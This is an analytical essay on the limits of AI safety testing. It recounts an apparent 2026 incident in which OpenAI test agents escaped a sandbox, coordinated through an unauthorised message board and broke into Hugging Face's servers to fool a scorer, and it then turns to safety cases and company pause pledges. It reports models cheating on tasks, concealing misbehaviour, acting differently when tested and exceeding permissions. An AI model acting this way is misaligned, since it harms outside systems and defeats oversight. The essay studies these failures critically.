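Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and testers try *n* cases at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, they need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million trials. If people then used the model a billion times, the tests would still be consistent with up to a thousand failures.

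The trials also have to resemble real use, which is achievable for common, minor harms. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. From these labels, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. When OpenAI checked the method on the older model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer harms. But the method covers only situations that have already come up in conversations, so it can't estimate how often a model will do something it hasn't yet had the chance to do.

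Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert behaviour across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Häggström concludes that safety tests are circular, because their results are meaningful only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

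Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and their developers can read it, which gives testers further evidence about whether a model is safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR called this "a reassuring sign" because if OpenAI could catch these fairly open faults, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too. It also said it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It is therefore hard to say what test result would show that a model is safe, since good behaviour could also mean that the model is hiding its faults. METR thought no ordinary test before release could settle the matter, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

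Tests of what a model can do have a separate problem, which is that the models are outgrowing them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
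|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data from several long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That inference was reasonable, but it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

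Finally, each test result applies to only one model, and developers keep making new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI was using an internal research model about the same size as Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other copies of itself, and never meant to release it. METR's evaluation of Sol did not cover the internal model.

Häggström points out that even testing "before deployment" carries risk, because it gives the testers a model that may be dangerous.

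### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the research model and Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string of characters called a flag. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off safeguards that would normally stop such attacks and ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. However, the agents could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they got out of the sandbox through it.

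OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and replied, and the service turned into a message board that OpenAI hadn't intended or authorised. The company had several chances to notice:

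| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | One team saw some of the activity around this time, but the leaders who handled July's outage didn't grasp its significance |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
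| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped the test and made the link to Hugging Face |

Axios reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs before the Hugging Face breach and failed to act on others (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

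OpenAI invited in three investigators from outside safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what happened after 8 July. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online, and the attack began the next day. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

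Most of this began with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up, and turned to cheating instead.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking anything, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Early press accounts were more favorable to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's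 data and may not even have regarded this as cheating.

Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it. One paused because it had no permission to damage real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as authorisation. A few refused outright. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

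The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and told the police. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data had been affected. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was nine days after the attack began, eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents using the board, and almost ten weeks after the first note.

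Before the attack, the people best placed to judge were fairly confident. On 26 June, the day agents took control of the package service, METR published its reassurance about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. OpenAI's system card, dated 9 July, describes GPT-5.6 Sol as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Two days later, a group of agents that included copies of Sol was inside Hugging Face. The card was not exactly wrong, because Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and its agents mostly followed paths that the research model had opened. But OpenAI's conclusion was about a model working alone, and many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

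Both METR and OpenAI had evidence of bad behaviour. METR had recorded Sol's cheating, and according to the system card, GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' instructions more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. But they underestimated how far the same tendencies could go when hundreds of agents, many of them copies of a more persistent model, had several days to work on an impossible task. One of the investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

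OpenAI also used the words "warning shot", and afterwards paused some of its training. But it argued that its existing methods would have worked if it had used them. It had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version running by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents openly described their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after making the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

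The investigators could not have done so. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its security failures and its planned repairs, and OpenAI chose the dates they could study. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. To get through these, they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

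### Building a safety case

If no test can establish safety, a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Its author starts with an overall claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. For an AI system, the argument usually combines some of these three claims: the system can't cause the harm, other safeguards would stop it, and the system wouldn't try.

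Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for running ExploitGym in July, with the overall claim that the test would harm nobody outside the company. It might have looked like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't leave the sandbox | OpenAI had tested and validated it | They got out through unknown flaws in a connected service |
| Each agent works alone | OpenAI hadn't given them a way to communicate | About 1,200 of them communicated |
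| Staff would notice an escape | Security software had raised alerts before | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack |
| Staff would stop a dangerous test | OpenAI had a plan for safety incidents | Staff let the test continue on 27 June |

All of the claims had some support, but they all failed, partly because they weren't independent. Suppose a sandbox and an alarm each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a flaw that defeats both, they both fail at least 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. At OpenAI, the package service let agents reach the internet and also let them pool what they had learned about defeating other controls. The company has since said that its safeguards must be independent.

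A safety case also can't cover a danger that its author never thought of. An author who assumed that agents worked alone would have estimated only what one agent could do. Safety cases also go out of date. OpenAI warned in its technical report that one-time security guarantees don't last, because production systems keep changing. If a new model replaced the old one, the case would need new evidence, even if both models were the same size.

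Someone also has to judge the safety case, and a developer that judges its own has a strong incentive to approve it when a rival is close behind. METR did its June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR said this review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

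A safety case is still useful because the developer has to write down its assumptions where others can challenge them. A critic who read "each agent works alone" in June could have checked that assumption with the team that had seen the message board in May.

### The case for learning by repair

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this approach has the wrong goal. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly and cautious industries adapt slowest, which leaves time to find and fix faults.

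They also deny that safety is a property of a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a charity or a fraudster will send it, so much of the defence has to come from email filters, banks and the police. Society should therefore invest in *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make things worse, because a failure at one of them would affect everyone and fewer outsiders would have the experience to respond.

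Their view has a lot of historical support. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes, and nobody could have written today's aviation rules in 1910. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this pattern of learning by using a technology and seeing it go wrong. Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack, OpenAI's customers lost no data, the maker of the package service learned about flaws in its product, and OpenAI strengthened its security.

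But learning by repair works only if people survive the failure, notice it and fix it before the next one. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. Slow adoption didn't help, because the model that did most of the damage had never been released. Aviation requires a new airliner to pass certification before it carries passengers, rather than relying on repair alone, because some failures are too harmful to learn from.

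Narayanan and Kapoor are right about harms that are common and reversible, which include most of what goes wrong with today's AI products. Demanding proof of safety before release would waste a great deal of effort in those cases. The disagreement is over whether an AI system could cause a first failure too large to repair. They think ordinary controls make this unlikely. Someone who gives it even a 1% chance has a reason to want evidence of safety in advance for the systems that might cause such a failure, while leaving the rest to trial and error.

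### Could partial safety make things worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a stranger objection in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it will only let her climb higher before she falls, so a kind onlooker should refuse.

They make the same argument about AI in four steps. A serious failure will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful by then. And people shouldn't do what they expect will make things worse.

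A numerical example shows how strong the argument is. The philosophers suggest counting as a failure any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose an AI system would fail early and kill 10,000 people without a certain safety measure, but with the measure would run until it was powerful enough to kill 100 million. If failure is certain either way, the measure leads to almost 100 million more deaths. If the measure might also prevent the later failure, it reduces expected deaths only if the remaining chance of failure is below 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.01%. A measure that prevented the later failure 99% of the time would still raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 1 million.

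Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety research could improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures depend on fallible people to design and enforce them, and near-perfect safety takes increasingly precise control, whereas harm needs no precision. Even if safety stays ahead on average, one brief lapse is enough for harm to occur. They also doubt that learning from each failure would solve the problem, because the same reasoning applies the next time the danger grows.

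The weakest step in the argument is the claim that failure is certain. A 1% annual risk becomes a 99% risk over 500 years, but over ten years it is less than 10%. Failure is close to certain only if people keep building more powerful systems indefinitely and the risk never falls towards zero. The onlooker in the story can give the climber chalk or withhold it, but can't ask the climber to come down. Developers and governments can stop at a given level of capability, or refuse to go further until the evidence improves. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support bans on some AI research or limits on computer hardware, so it is an argument against safety measures used to justify building ever more powerful systems.

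Unlike chalk, many safety measures can limit the damage when something goes wrong. The philosophers concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them on the way down. Isolating a sandbox properly is similar, since it makes an escape less likely and also limits what an escaped agent can reach. Their objection applies best to measures that make a product seem reliable enough to sell but leave its worst failures untouched, and competition rewards those measures most.

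Letting AI systems fail early wouldn't help much either, even if anyone were willing to accept 10,000 deaths to learn from the failure, because early failures are useful only when people act on them. OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions in May and again in June, doing little harm, and the company continued its tests each time.

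## Whether companies keep promises to slow down

OpenAI's staff had to decide in the middle of a test whether to stop it, and they let it run. Companies make promises in advance partly to avoid leaving such decisions to people who are busy, hopeful or behind schedule. The most important safety promise is to pause, which means to stop training or releasing models when the precautions are no longer enough for the danger.

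A promise to slow down has four parts. The *trigger* is the event that puts the promise into effect, usually a model gaining a dangerous ability. The *safeguard* is what the company must have in place before it continues. The *judge* decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguard is good enough. The *exception* lets the company continue anyway in certain circumstances. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until its filters stop 99% of such requests. Its own safety officer would judge both the model's ability and the filters, and the promise would lapse if a rival released a similar model without filters.

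The promise can fail without anyone openly breaking it. The officer can find the test results unclear, and the company can measure the 99% against easy requests. A rival's carelessness also releases the company from the promise, just when the public most needs it.

### Anthropic's original pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a given ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

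The policy did change Anthropic's conduct. To meet the third level, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built software that screens users' requests and Claude's answers, and turned these protections on in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) credits the policy with prompting this work.

Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether its models have met the triggers. Claude now passes most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon with Claude's help. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

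Another trigger concerned automated research. Once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. In the policy's public version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It also no longer promises to publish the case, though it has published separate reports on the risk that its models could sabotage its work.

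Anthropic also adjusted the safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied the third level, it amended a footnote on which thieves its security had to stop. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. The company had left the levels above the third largely undefined.

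The company also judged its own compliance, though it was fairly candid about its lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception widened in the second version, which let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That situation is ordinary in a close race against careless rivals.

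### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It still promises to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do, but it will add stronger ones only if other companies do the same or it has a clear lead. It moved its most demanding measures, such as security against theft by a state, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

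Anthropic first explained that the ambiguous triggers gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also complained that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And it doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone, since the research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also report a worry that a company that stopped while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-developer game, that company is the careful developer with a careless rival, and it gets the lowest payoff.

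The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a trigger, because admitting it could force a costly pause. A less demanding promise can therefore produce more honest reports.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals didn't follow. He accepts that the company is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that if the pledge had depended on rivals all along, Anthropic could have written that directly. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

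Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old pledge, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. Their defence is reasonable, but it also means that the old pledge was never a guarantee. They say the rewrite also gave up a believable way to warn outsiders, who have reason to believe a company that stops selling a product because it is dangerous, but not one that publishes an alarming report and keeps selling.

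Anthropic still does most of the judging of whether it keeps its promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has also been able to request a review.

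### Other companies' exceptions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's take account of what rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer.

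Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely, which broadens a point Google DeepMind (2025) had made about security. Suppose three companies each have a copy of a dangerous model, and spies have a 30% chance of stealing each copy. The chance that they get at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 66%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%, but if all three do so it falls to 14%. The example supports common rules, but it gives a company much less reason to wait for them, because acting alone still helps.

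OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the careless developer does limit it, but only loosely. If one company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, every other company can lower its own standard a long way and truthfully say that it isn't the worst. Each company also decides internally when the exception applies. In its review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk found that Google DeepMind's policy still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

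### What the companies did in 2026

The companies held back more in 2026 than these exceptions suggest. In August, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training aimed at deployment, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Outsiders could not directly observe either pause, and other work continued during both.

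On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. Several steps followed:

| Step | Trigger | Cost | Who could check | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | An internal model evaded safeguards and reached the internet | Lost time against rivals | OpenAI | Work on less capable models |
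| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | A postponed launch | Anyone, as to the release; OpenAI, as to internal use | Sales of earlier models |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | None | Audits and a board committee | An outside auditor for each company | All development |
| Anthropic delays its next model, 30 November | None; it says there was no incident | At least six weeks | METR, within the access it has | Research and sales with existing models |
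| Anthropic adopts a waiting period, 30 November | Each new model that advances the frontier | Up to 14 days per model | METR, within the access it has | Capability research with older models |

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's September pause came after something had already gone wrong. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals kept comparable standards. Outsiders can't verify that cost. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists among the year's safety incidents, was easier to observe. But a release date is a poor guide to danger, because a model can do damage before it is released, as happened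 at Hugging Face.

Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said that the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend it if progress disappointed him. This is more impressive than a pause after an accident, but it is hard to distinguish from a project running late, because only people with inside knowledge can confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. METR, which agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices, might be able to confirm this, but thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

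Under the waiting period, Anthropic must hold a new frontier model back for 14 days before using it in research that would make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, compared with 50 to 75% for the longer wait. If AI systems shortened the cycle to 28 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by up to 50%. The rule therefore does little to slow today's pace but would slow runaway self-improvement somewhat, provided Anthropic kept to it. METR found in November that AI assistance was already making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

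In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, of things Anthropic kept doing, including making deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and spending heavily on speeding up AI research internally. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of those decisions.

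Of these steps, the White House accord does the least to slow development, because a company could adopt all of its controls, useful as they are, and still train its next model at full speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. They also promise to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

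In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a model without being obliged to. Its written policies were a poor guide to what it would do, in this case for the better. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and circumstances in the autumn were unusually favourable. Several rivals had endorsed slowing down, and Berkowitz suggests that restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

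Both chief executives have since made bigger promises. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely. Neither promise has a defined trigger or an outside judge to decide when it applies. thezvi doubts that Amodei would recognise when to stop, or would stop if he did.

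### The race to the top

Amodei's case for building frontier models at all rests on what he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to spread them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract good staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

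There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and in September 2026 OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators. But these steps were a smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and companies can also copy each other in weakening commitments. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the February rewrite as an excuse to do so.

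Amodei concedes that a leading company, though it has more influence over the others, "also accelerates the field". thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore starts two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. In a hypothetical race with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the risk might fall by a quarter, to 15%, if rivals copied the leader's precautions. If the faster race also left less time for safety research and raised that risk by a third, it would be back at 20%.

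Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's track record validates the strategy, but that record can't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. He also says a company that is behind can still pull others upwards, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for insisting on first place and fits badly with a remark Calvin attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place".

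### Would stopping hand the lead to China?

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", by which he mainly means China. In his September essay, which Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who cited the same danger to argue against any slowdown. He still dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, to prove that they weren't just seeking favourable regulation.

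If the leading side paused for long enough, it would lose its lead. If American developers were a year ahead and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Americans could stop for a year, or work at half speed for two, before the Chinese caught up. A six-week delay would use up less than an eighth of that lead, but nine such delays would exhaust it. The risk of losing the lead is smaller if the followers make progress partly by copying the leader, because a slower leader then slows them too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

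Governments can also protect a lead by slowing their rivals, and Amodei supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. So by his account, the fear of China limits how long a slowdown can last but doesn't rule one out.

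A lead is also worth little if spies can steal the models behind it. In February Anthropic moved security against theft by states from the list of things it promises to do itself to the list of things it wants the whole industry to do. As long as companies can't stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, building better models faster may give that government better models too. Time spent fixing security holes could preserve more of the lead than the delay would lose.

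The argument applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his real reasons for objecting are the benefits of AI and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely, and he would need to defend those separately. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared the American companies' second thoughts, so a joint pause is unlikely for now, though it may still be desirable.

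### Investors and competition law

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days later. The shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose by about 10%, to $101.10, on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will accept a delay of that length. By contrast, Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that AI shares fell in September after the industry's leaders called for slower development.

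Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against shareholders' returns, so the law doesn't require it to go as fast as possible. The pressure to do so is more practical, because a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computers and harder to keep employees who hold shares. Altman said OpenAI delayed its listing because of safety work, which it would do better as a private company.

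If every developer slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others, but investors who had paid for rapid growth would still lose money. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI facilities could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, so a slowdown would affect far more people than the companies' shareholders. That gives politicians a reason to hesitate too.

Agreeing to slow down also carries legal risk. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Courts judge many agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's warning that businesses unsure of what is legal may avoid even useful cooperation. It recommends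 official reassurance, like a 2014 statement in which US regulators told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

That precedent would help companies share news of a dangerous fault, but it doesn't fit a joint slowdown. Brookings wants safety cooperation that leaves prices, output and the intensity of competition alone, and a slowdown deliberately reduces output. Companies would also have to reveal when they planned to train their next models so that they could check on each other. The regulators contrasted technical data with this kind of information about future output and business plans.

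Altman said in September that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. This is true of anything a company does alone, such as publicly delaying its own model in the hope that others follow. OpenAI has also decided to publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so that others can track its progress. It wants developers to agree on thresholds, based on perplexity and other tests, that nobody will cross without better safeguards.

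Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the gaps in that plan. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

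## Consent to a risk that everyone shares

The limit that Altman and Brockman propose would still leave AI companies to decide how much danger everyone else lives with. Many of their critics object to that arrangement even if the companies choose well, because nobody asked the people in danger. The objection has four premises:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk without their consent wrongs them, unless a special justification applies.
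2. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a serious risk.
3. Not everyone has consented.
4. No special justification applies.

Anyone who accepts all four has to conclude that building frontier AI wrongs the people who haven't agreed to it. This is true even if no catastrophe happens, just as a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire.

### Risks people already impose on each other

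People put each other at risk all day without asking, so the first premise is less obvious than Russian roulette makes it look. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of someone who makes toast, which creates a chance of perhaps one in billions that a fire will kill a neighbour. The neighbour presumably has no right to forbid this, and the first premise allows it because a risk that small isn't serious. Driving is harder to excuse, because road crashes kill more than a million people a year, many of them pedestrians, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission.

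The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson convincingly explains why driving is still permissible. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic endangers pedestrians, but they also take buses, eat food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. Many of them also drive, and so impose the same kind of risk on others.

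A family under a flight path may never fly, so they get less than passengers do in return for the risk they bear. But the chance of a plane hitting their house is tiny, and many countries make the airline pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. The family can also move, at some cost.

Suppose a laboratory breeds a more contagious strain of bird flu to help prepare a vaccine. A leak could kill millions of people in other countries who have never heard of the laboratory. They couldn't escape the risk by moving, and the laboratory could never compensate them. The research might also save their lives, so it isn't plainly wrong, but few people would leave the decision to the laboratory's director. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017 while officials worked out how to review them.

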